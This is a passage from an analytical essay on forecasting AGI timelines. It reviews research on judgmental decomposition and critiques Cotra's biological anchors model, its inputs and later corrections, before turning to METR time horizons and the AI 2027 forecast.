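Later work was less encouraging. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that the method helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers, because people have little feel for them. An error in the earlier study illustrates the problem. The study originally gave the number of postcards in the contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, which would have been more than 10,000 for every person in the Philadelphia area. The researchers missed the misprint, and others repeated the number in their own papers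 without questioning it.

MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and gave them ten questions, four with small numbers as answers and six with large ones. Each error below is the average (geometric mean) of the factors by which people were wrong.

| Quantity | True value | Error when guessed directly | Error when estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
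| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 3.71 inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US | 3.5 million square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million pairs | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
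| Men's trousers made in a year | 124 million pairs | 17 | 10 |
| World wheat harvest | 4.2 billion bushels | 46 | 6.9 |

Breaking the guess into parts improved estimates of five of the six large numbers but worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. Not all of these differences were statistically significant, but the pattern matched MacGregor and Armstrong's reanalysis of a 1988 experiment. In that experiment, estimating in parts cut the typical error for six large and uncertain quantities from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3, but raised it for five easier ones from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

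The question about Argentine immigrants shows how the method fails. The researchers had assumed people would know one of the parts, the population of the United States, but the typical answer was off by a factor of about two. Participants disagreed as much about each part as other people did about the whole, so the parts were no easier to estimate. The correct answer was 2,800, but the middle half of the combined answers ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. More than three quarters of the participants were therefore too high, and multiplying their overestimates of the parts made the final error worse.

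Estimating in parts also made people a little less overconfident, but their answers weren't close to the truth any more often. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 11% did. People who estimated in parts expected 33% to, and 9% did.

*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor's 2001 review, is similarly cautious. It recommends estimating in parts only when the forecaster can judge the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also recommends breaking the problem up in several ways and combining the answers, which should help when one breakdown misleads every forecaster.

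### What the list leaves out

In the examples so far, the parts of a guess are multiplied together, but many forecasts begin with a list of possible causes or obstacles. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested what happens when that list is incomplete. They showed some people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh category for all other problems. Others saw a version with three of the named causes missing. Participants estimated how many out of 100 failures each category would explain.

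Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram blamed the starter, the ignition or vandalism for 39% of failures and other problems for another 7.8%. When the diagram left out those three causes, the "other" category should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose to only 14%.

| Who answered | "Other" with the full diagram | What it should have been with three causes missing | What people gave it |
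|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants, first version | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Ordinary participants, second version | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Professional mechanics | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, yet they moved only about two fifths of the missing probability into the last category. Only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full diagram and 16 with the shorter one, so the exact figure is uncertain. In a further experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

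A model of AGI timelines is a similar diagram. It can include computing power, spending and algorithms, but it may omit whatever will cause the longest delay. Lifland set his own median later than his model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Judging by the mechanics, such adjustments are usually too small. A model could also omit a route to AGI, which could make its date too late, and people would probably underestimate that omission too.

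Listing the parts of an event can change how likely people think it is, even when the list is complete. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Most people think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Describing an event in more detail, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

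Tversky and Koehler tested whether people were just taking the longer description as a hint that the experimenter considers those causes important. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A random digit couldn't give such a hint, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

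A researcher could therefore raise people's estimates for AGI by 2040 by listing ways it might arrive, or lower them by listing ways it might be delayed, without giving anyone new information. This differs from the problem of multiplying too many conditions together because it affects the answer to a single question. A forecaster can check her own work for it by writing out both lists in similar detail and seeing whether her probabilities still add up to 100%. She might also picture 100 possible futures and count those with AGI by 2040, since Tversky and Koehler found a smaller effect when people judged frequencies.

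The effect can also go the other way. Wisniewski and his co-authors found that mentioning an atypical example could make people judge the whole category less likely. So lowering every estimate that came from a detailed list won't correct for unpacking.

### Simple rules against experts

In some fields, very simple models have done better than the experts whose judgements went into them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected several cases in 1979. In one, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures of background and ability. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

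Researchers then fitted a formula to each judge's predictions without using the real grades. Each formula gave the ten measures fixed weights that reflected how much that judge tended to rely on them. The formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the real grades. A formula that weighted every measure equally did better still, at 0.60.

These results suggest that a model can improve on the intuitions it contains. The fitted formulas contained only the judges' own opinions about which facts mattered, but they applied those opinions the same way every time. People are less consistent when they are tired, distracted or impressed by one unusual detail.

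Formulas also have an advantage in areas other than grades. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared human judgement with a formula or statistical rule. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were in 6% to 16%, depending on how the researchers analysed the data. In the rest, neither had much of an advantage.

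This is hard to apply to AGI. The Illinois formulas removed inconsistency across many similar cases, but a forecaster gives only one date for AGI. The closest she can come is to average several guesses she made at different times. The correlations also measured only how well a formula ranked students. A formula could rank them perfectly and still predict every grade too high, and that is the only kind of error that matters when forecasting a single date.

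Above all, researchers knew how the earlier cases had turned out. Dawes's equal weights needed no fitting, but someone had to choose the ten measures and know that high test scores go with high grades. They knew this because thousands of students had already graduated. The cost models that beat energy experts in an earlier section were also based on years of past prices. Nobody can learn which measures to include for AGI in this way, because there is no group of past AGI projects, some successful and some not, to study.

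Forecasting tournaments would be a better place to test the method, because hundreds of people answer questions that resolve within months. In a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015, forecasters who received about an hour of training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who received none. But the training covered several techniques, including the use of base rates, so the result doesn't show how much breaking questions into parts helped, if at all.

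In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested how 38 instructions affected the forecasts of several language models from 2024. Most made almost no difference to accuracy. Telling the models to consider base rates helped slightly, while telling them to reason in explicit Bayesian steps made them noticeably less accurate. Newer models and people may respond differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more formal procedure improves forecasts.

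### What a forecast of AGI has going for it

The date of AGI is uncertain enough for decomposition to be worth trying. But the experiments suggest that the method works mainly by replacing a huge, unfamiliar number with smaller, familiar ones, and models of AGI often do the reverse. A year such as 2040 is easy to think about, but to calculate it, a forecaster may have to estimate how many operations a second a brain performs. Carlsmith's estimate and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, both described in the previous section, differed by a factor of at least 100,000. Even if progress runs at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, that disagreement moves the date by ten years.

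Some of the parts are easier to estimate than the whole because they have records, such as the price of computing power, the size of training runs and the amount that companies spend. *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, a study of 12 series such as car and airline accidents, suggests hindcasting each part separately, which means "forecasting" past values and checking them against the records. A forecaster can do this for computing prices today.

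The threshold has no track record to test it against, and its error can easily outweigh the errors in all the other parts. Suppose three other parts of a forecast are each typically off by a factor of 2, the threshold is off by a factor of 100, and the errors are independent. The combined forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 117. Measuring the other three parts perfectly would reduce that only to 100. A model can therefore have mostly measured inputs and still be about as unreliable as its one bad guess.

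Errors in the parts are also likely to be correlated. Someone who overestimates how quickly researchers find new ideas may overestimate progress in algorithms, chips and robots alike. Sometimes a forecaster can choose the parts so that their errors cancel. Suppose she measures how fast AI systems are improving overall, then divides that improvement between better hardware and better algorithms. If she attributes too much of it to hardware, she attributes too little to algorithms, and the total stays the same. If she instead estimates the two separately from intuition, the errors need not cancel.

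MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a way to check whether a breakdown is worth using. About 20 people estimate the quantity directly, and the researcher also collects estimates of its parts. If the estimates of the parts, and the combined answers, agree more closely than the direct estimates do, the breakdown is promising. Researchers could do this for AGI before it arrives.

But people can agree closely and still be wrong. In the question about car accidents, half of the direct answers fell between 100,000 and 1.5 million, but the true number was 24 million. When people estimated in parts, they disagreed more, but their typical error fell from a factor of 93 to less than 2. AGI forecasters who agree closely could likewise be making the same mistake as each other.

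A model can still be useful if it is less accurate than the forecaster's guess. If the guess is typically off by a factor of 10, the four-part model is off by a factor of 13, and their errors are independent, averaging the two on a logarithmic scale reduces the error to a factor of about 5.6, because when one is much too high the other usually isn't. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by a factor of 10, which is no better than her guess alone. The relocation objection still applies here, because when the same optimism determines both her guess and her inputs, the model can't do much to correct it. She would do better to ask other people for the inputs, preferably before telling them what date she expects.

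## Tracing the inputs of a model: the biological anchors report

The threshold has been the weakest input in the AGI models described so far. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate it from biology. She worked at Open Philanthropy, which also published Davidson's hazard model. She defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She asked when someone could afford enough computation to train a single model with that impact, and her median estimate was 2050.

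In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the report the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s but thinks its date is no longer plausible. Cotra published her spreadsheet, code and doubts along with the date, so anyone can trace the date through its inputs and look for the one that was wrong.

### How much computation would it take?

Cotra measured computation in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so she asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has several possible answers, which she called biological anchors.

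The lowest anchor is based on one human lifetime. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and takes a billion seconds (about 32 years) to reach its peak, it uses 10²⁴ FLOP by then. Machines learn less efficiently than people. The language model GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. Cotra therefore multiplied the brain's total by about 1,000, a figure she chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

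The highest anchor counts the computation done by all animals with neurons over the course of evolution. Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. She assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three anchors in between start from an artificial neural network that uses ten times as much computation as the brain. The cost of training it is

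training FLOP = F × H × D,

where F is the FLOP the network performs for each second of experience, H is the length of a training example in seconds, and D is the number of examples. Cotra set F at 10¹⁶. Judging by existing networks, she expected this one to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and to need more examples the more parameters it had. If it needs one example per parameter (a round number for illustration) and each lasts 30 seconds, training takes about 10³² FLOP. If each example lasts a year, training takes about 10³⁸.

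H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. Someone training a network to predict the next word can tell almost at once, but training it to plan a long project might require examples that last months. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, so she made separate anchors for short, medium and long horizons. Horizon length differs from METR's time horizon, which applies to finished systems.

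The genome anchor also assumes a network that uses about as much computation as the brain and trains on long examples, but the network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

Cotra then ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have paid for it already. The table combines her weights with typical requirements from a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress.

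| Anchor | Typical requirement in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, examples up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

### When could someone afford it?

The middle of this distribution is close to 10³⁵ FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of the time. All these requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

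- **Spending.** The largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, up from about $1 million in 2019. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and after that grow with the economy at about 3% a year.
- **Hardware.** The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years.
- **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

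A reader can roughly reproduce her date by hand, assuming that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year (which is within her range) and that spending reaches its limit in about 2042. The table shows how many orders of magnitude each trend contributes.

| Period | Spending | Hardware | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 2025–2042 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 2042–2047 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
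| **All years** | **5.7** | **3.2** | **3.1** | **12.0** |

The gap closes in about 2047. Cotra's full model, which allows for every possible requirement, gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The model's probability of TAI was about 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100.

### Which inputs come from data?

Some of Cotra's inputs are measured and some are guessed. Others are derived, meaning that she calculated them from other numbers.

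| Input | Cotra's figure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's computation | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | Derived from rough biological data |
| Computation an AI needs compared with the brain | 10 times as much | Guessed |
| Number of parameters | 3 × 10¹⁴ | Derived from the design of existing networks |
| Growth in examples with parameters | To the power of about 0.8 | Measured on much smaller networks |
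| Horizon length | One second to several years | Guessed |
| Weights on the anchors | 5% to 30% | Guessed |
| Spending | $1 billion by 2025, then doubling every two years | Guessed, with past megaprojects as a guide |
| Hardware prices | Halving every 2.5 years | Measured, then adjusted by judgement |
| Algorithmic progress | Halving every 2 to 3.5 years | Measured on one narrow task, then adjusted by judgement |

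An error in the first row has a more than proportional effect on the requirement, because a higher estimate for the brain means both more computation per second and more parameters. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as Cotra estimated, the requirement for the neural network anchors rises by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain was at least 100,000 times hers, which would raise the requirement by at least nine orders of magnitude.

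Cotra warned readers about three of these inputs. She called the horizon length her "biggest source of uncertainty" and said her hardware forecasts were the "most likely to be knowably mistaken". She also wrote that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" out of the model's main components.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, from 2013, which covered mostly older kinds of software. Her colleague Paul Christiano thought its results implied a halving every 13 to 36 months.

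She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured. Researchers can work directly on a well-defined test such as image classification, but nobody can yet test whether a new method reduces the compute needed to train TAI. TAI might also need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. Her argument was reasonable, but she acknowledged "massive room for judgment" about how large the adjustment should be, and said some readers would want to adjust in the other direction.

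### Do brains show what AGI needs?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He also thought that if AGI arrived as late as 2040, its makers would use an approach that nobody knew in 2021, and that Cotra's parameters and training examples might not describe it.

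He was also suspicious of the date. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050, and a half-joking law named after the writer Charles Platt says that AI forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. This suspicion is the relocation objection applied to Cotra's inputs.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered the first argument in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* by treating the model's date as a rough upper limit. Training an enormous network by brute force is wasteful, but if it would work at all, somebody will probably have built TAI that way or found a cheaper way by the time someone can afford it. A new method would then make TAI arrive earlier without making the model wrong. He also pointed out that people could rely on the report without settling on 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and some people who used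 the same analysis had medians of 15 years or less.

But even a rough upper limit depends on brute force working, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. Cotra put a 10% probability on none of the anchors being enough. A limit is also much less informative than a median. If TAI will probably arrive by 2050, it could arrive in 2030 or 2045, and people would prepare very differently for those two dates. Cotra preferred to treat her result as a rough central estimate, because she thought it was probably too optimistic about the next few years and too pessimistic about the distant future.

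Later events have partly supported each side. Yudkowsky expected a GPT-style model, scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind, to mostly stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Alexander finds that progress has stayed fairly smooth and measurable, with no change of method as large as the one Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The test is imperfect because since 2024 companies have also made models more capable by letting them do more computation before answering. Yudkowsky's belief that 2050 was too late has held up better than the 2050 date.

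### A date that depends on a few numbers

The blogger nostalgebraist made a different criticism, that a seemingly complicated model can depend on only one or two inputs. He pointed to Moore's law, because if computing keeps getting cheaper forever, someone will eventually be able to afford even an absurd requirement. Alexander replies that the model is still useful because it calculates when that will happen. In the hand calculation, cheaper hardware closes only about a quarter of the gap.

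In passing, nostalgebraist also questioned the forecast of algorithmic progress. He thought more people should admit when they have spent little time on something, as Cotra did here, but he complained that "she spent time on the wrong things".

A sensitivity analysis can show which inputs are worth spending time on. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the hand calculation while holding the others fixed.

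| Change | Date the gap closes |
|---|---|
| None | 2047 |
| Hardware prices halve every 3.5 years | 2052 |
| Requirement 1,000 times higher | 2059 |
| Requirement 1,000 times lower | 2038 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown measured | 2040 |
| Every 13 months, the fastest rate in Cotra's sources | 2038 |

A faster rate of algorithmic progress therefore mattered about as much as a thousandfold cut in the requirement. Yet Cotra used a single fixed rate of progress for each anchor, even though her distribution for the requirement covered many orders of magnitude.

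Marius Hobbhahn (2022) argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that fixed rates like these made the model overconfident. With growth fixed, TAI could arrive early only if it needed very little computation, so Cotra's model gave a low probability to dates before 2030. Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress and thought TAI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040.

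Hobbhahn was right about this, but a distribution based on the research available in 2020 would not have been wide enough. The hand calculation gives 2038 even with the fastest rate in Cotra's sources. A careful sensitivity analysis would have shown that the input was important and worth more study, but not how far off it was.

### When other forecasters supplied the inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that tested whether other people would choose better inputs. The participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. About 30 of them answered each question that matched one of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and kept Cotra's estimates of the requirement.

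| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| **Resulting median for TAI** | **2050** | **About 2090** |

The model's date moved 40 years later, mostly because of slower growth in spending. The biological estimates, based on the brain, worms and the genome, did not change. The comparison is rough because the superforecasters answered slightly different questions (for example, they forecast algorithmic progress on image classification).

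The superforecasters' inputs were not obviously better, either. By the time Hadshar published the comparison in July 2023, the largest training run had already cost more than they expected for the end of 2024. Their forecast for the price of computation was also less accurate than Cotra's. Getting inputs from other people therefore has limits, because even skilled forecasters can misjudge a fast-moving trend.

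The exercise also revealed a disagreement between the model's output and the superforecasters' own forecasts, which asking only for a date would not have shown. With their inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They must have thought Cotra's requirements were far too low, or expected obstacles that the model leaves out. They may also have been inconsistent, since 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

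### How the inputs turned out

By 2025 forecasters could compare Cotra's trends with five years of data. John Crox did this for Tom Davidson's later version of the model, using Epoch AI's measurements and its projections for the next few years. According to Alexander, Crox found that effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the gain from better algorithms, was growing 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra and Davidson had expected.

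At a constant rate, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes

12 / log10(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years at 3.6-fold, and
12 / log10(10.7) ≈ 11.7 years at 10.7-fold.

The faster growth moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. Most of the difference comes from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected them to improve about 1.3-fold a year, but Epoch AI found they were improving 3.0-fold. Cotra and Davidson's forecasts for spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but they left out the increasing length of training runs, which added a little more growth. Correcting only Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress would have changed the result of the hand calculation to 2033.

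The slower figure is less certain than the faster one. *Takeoff speeds update*, a post that revises Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data, puts current growth at about 12-fold a year and growth in the original at about 2.5-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 11 years at the first rate and 30 years at the second. No single rate describes Cotra's model well, because she expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Her rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.4, which explains why her median was 2050 rather than 2042.

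Estimates of algorithmic progress have risen a long way since the report.

| Estimate | Time to halve the requirement | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2- to 1.4-fold |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1.6 years | 1.5-fold |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Epoch AI's figure in Crox's review, 2025 | 7.6 months | 3.0-fold |

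Cotra's adjustment explains part of her error. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, the hand calculation would have given 2040, about halfway between the dates produced by her assumption and by the newer figure. The rest of the error comes from the measurement. Alexander reports that later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between tasks. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, with few large savings left, while researchers at the frontier of AI still had plenty of room for improvement.

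Even a measured input can therefore mislead if the wrong thing was measured. The 3.0-fold figure has the same weakness because it describes recent AI systems, and nobody can measure how quickly the cost of training TAI is falling until someone has trained it.

### Why the worms mattered less

Critics mocked the anchors more than any other part of the report, especially the evolution anchor, which counts the computation of prehistoric worms. But Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 10%, and the very low requirement of the single-lifetime anchor roughly offset its very high one. Alexander notes that the model's date barely changes if it keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours or days.

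Faster growth makes the choice of anchor matter even less. This table shows when effective compute would reach each requirement if it started at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grew at a constant rate.

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short examples | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium examples | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long examples | 2045 | 2034 |
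| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, the anchors' dates all fall within a 12-year span, even though the highest requirement is ten trillion times the lowest. The dates were further apart in Cotra's original model because she expected growth to slow once spending reached its limit, so Hadshar is also right that the original model was very sensitive to the requirement. That sensitivity looks less important in hindsight because growth turned out to be much faster and Cotra's central estimate has not yet proved badly wrong.

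Growth can't stay that fast indefinitely. Epoch AI's figure includes a 3.6-fold yearly increase in computation. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years and training runs don't get longer, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold each year. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach 1% of American GDP, around $300 billion, in just under six years. So the later dates in the right-hand column are probably too early. If TAI needs ten or a hundred times more computation than the central estimate, growth could slow before companies reach that amount, and the delay would be longer than the table suggests.

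### When AI speeds up AI research

Cotra left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which Davidson added in 2023. In his model, AI takes over some of the work of designing chips and algorithms before it can do everything. Effective compute then grows faster, which allows AI to take over more of the work. Alexander reports that this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

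Davidson's model needs at least two thresholds, because AI has to start helping before it can do every job. An important input is the gap between the effective compute needed to automate the easier tasks and that needed for the hardest. A 10,000-fold gap, for example, would take 7.2 years to cross if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and less if AI's own contribution sped up that growth. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier post by Alexander, reports the model's prediction of about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. The size of the compute gap is another guess, and it has no biological anchor.

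When Crox reran this model with Epoch AI's figures, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The faster growth in those figures had a larger effect than the feedback Davidson had added. According to Alexander, AI had barely begun to accelerate its own development by 2026, so the feedback can't explain why progress has so far been faster than Cotra expected.

Epoch AI's model, GATE, also simulates the rest of the economy. In the model, companies earn money by automating work, then invest it in chips and factories that let them automate more. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the technical report, thought GATE handled this cycle better than Davidson's model. In one GATE result, the world reinvests more than a fifth of its yearly output in AI.

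GATE doesn't yet provide a corrected date to compare with Crox's. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* lists fitting the model to real-world data, and adjusting it to produce realistic predictions, as future work. Better data on growth would probably bring GATE's dates forward as well, but they would still depend on the training requirement, which comes from the same method that Cotra's report uses. Agreement between Cotra's, Davidson's and Epoch AI's models would be weak evidence for any date, since a mistake in the anchors would affect all three.

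### How much to trust the corrected date

Cotra's report did better than a bare date on several of the tests described at the start. It showed its reasoning in enough detail for nostalgebraist to question the input that was the main problem, a measurement of image classifiers, and for Crox to replace it. If Cotra had published only "2050", critics could have argued about whether that was too late, but they could not have found this problem.

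The openness was less useful to people who relied on the date. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report, Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux", and in 2022 she moved her median to 2040. But the report was more than 200 pages, and most people who cited it probably knew only the headline estimate. A reader who accepted its probabilities in 2020 would have put the chance of TAI by 2030 at only about 8%.

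It would have helped to use a distribution for the growth rate. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it passes the typical requirements for the lifetime, short-example and genome anchors by about 2030, and those anchors have a combined weight of 35%. If Cotra had assigned a 25% chance to growth that fast and kept her 8% probability for the other cases, her overall probability for 2030 would have been around 15%.

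Alexander is impressed that replacing one or two inputs turns the old forecast into one that matches current opinion. The match shows that the model's structure could use new data properly, but not that 2030 is right. Forecasters who now expect AGI around then have seen the same growth in AI that Crox put into the model, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. Machine-learning researchers in the 2023 and 2024 surveys described earlier gave a later combined date, in the 2040s, for machines doing every task.

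There are five years of data on spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, but the compute requirement remains almost untested because nobody has compared the anchors with a successful case. The lifetime anchor, which is the lowest, has had a partial test. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, it passed that anchor's typical requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2025, and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed. This counts against the anchor, although its distribution extended well above 10²⁸ FLOP. If growth continues at that rate, the next tests will come in about 2029 for short training examples and 2031 for medium ones.

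## Testing the shape of a curve: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Nobody can check Cotra's compute requirement until someone has trained a transformative AI. The AI Futures Project therefore began with what AI systems can already do. Its forecasters took a measured trend in AI ability, chose a level at which AI could replace human programmers, and calculated when the trend would reach that level. They also had to choose the shape of the curve used to extend the trend, and relying on intuition for that choice can affect the date as much as relying on it for any single number.

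### What METR's time horizon measures

The trend comes from METR, which collects tasks in programming and AI research and finds out how long skilled people take on each. AI systems complete nearly all tasks that take a person less than a minute, and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each system's success rates. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds, on average, at 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon is longer, because it only has to succeed half the time.

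*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the write-up of AI 2027's timelines model, starts from METR's first results. The 50% horizon had doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, and about every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, but the faster figure was based on only a few systems.

METR can't follow the trend much further with its present tasks. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland called the collection "basically saturated", meaning the best systems complete too many of the tasks for METR to find their limits. The latest 50% horizon at the time was about 14 hours. Longer tasks are much more expensive to add because METR has to design them and find skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

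The existing measurements have flaws too. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo noted that the people who attempted the longer tasks seemed more skilled than those who attempted the shorter ones. Because of how METR fits its curve, a system that improves on some tasks can even get a shorter measured horizon. He guessed that neither problem made much difference in practice.

### How AI 2027 got its date

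Lifland and Jurkovic tried to predict when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast and with many copies running at once. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, which only has to replace the company's existing coding staff. The simpler of their two models projects the trend in the 80% time horizon forward until it reaches a threshold.

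| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Measured |
| Time to double | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Measured, then adjusted by judgement |
| Threshold | 10 years of work | 1.5 months of work | Guessed |
| Chance that every doubling takes equally long | 45% | 50% | Guessed |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | Guessed |
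| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% | Guessed |

Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 working hours, and Lifland's is 20,000. Lifland thought an AI would need to handle about six months of real work, but he set the threshold at ten years on METR's scale because he expected METR's tests to overstate what a system can do in a real job. He was very unsure of this threshold, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

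The program ran many simulations, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges like this one. Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians for the superhuman coder both fell in 2027. The agreement is odd because Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, reaching Lifland's threshold would take over two years longer.

### A curve that reaches every threshold

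The explanation is mostly in the shape of the curve. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take 4.5n months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

The second formula never gives more than 45 months, so the horizon passes any threshold, however high, within that time, and at month 45 it becomes infinite. Forecasters call growth faster than exponential "superexponential", and this is an extreme kind. The table shows how many months each curve takes to reach three thresholds from a 15-minute horizon.

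| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady doublings | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 | 29 | 71 |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 | 168 |
| 2.4 million hours (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 | 365 |

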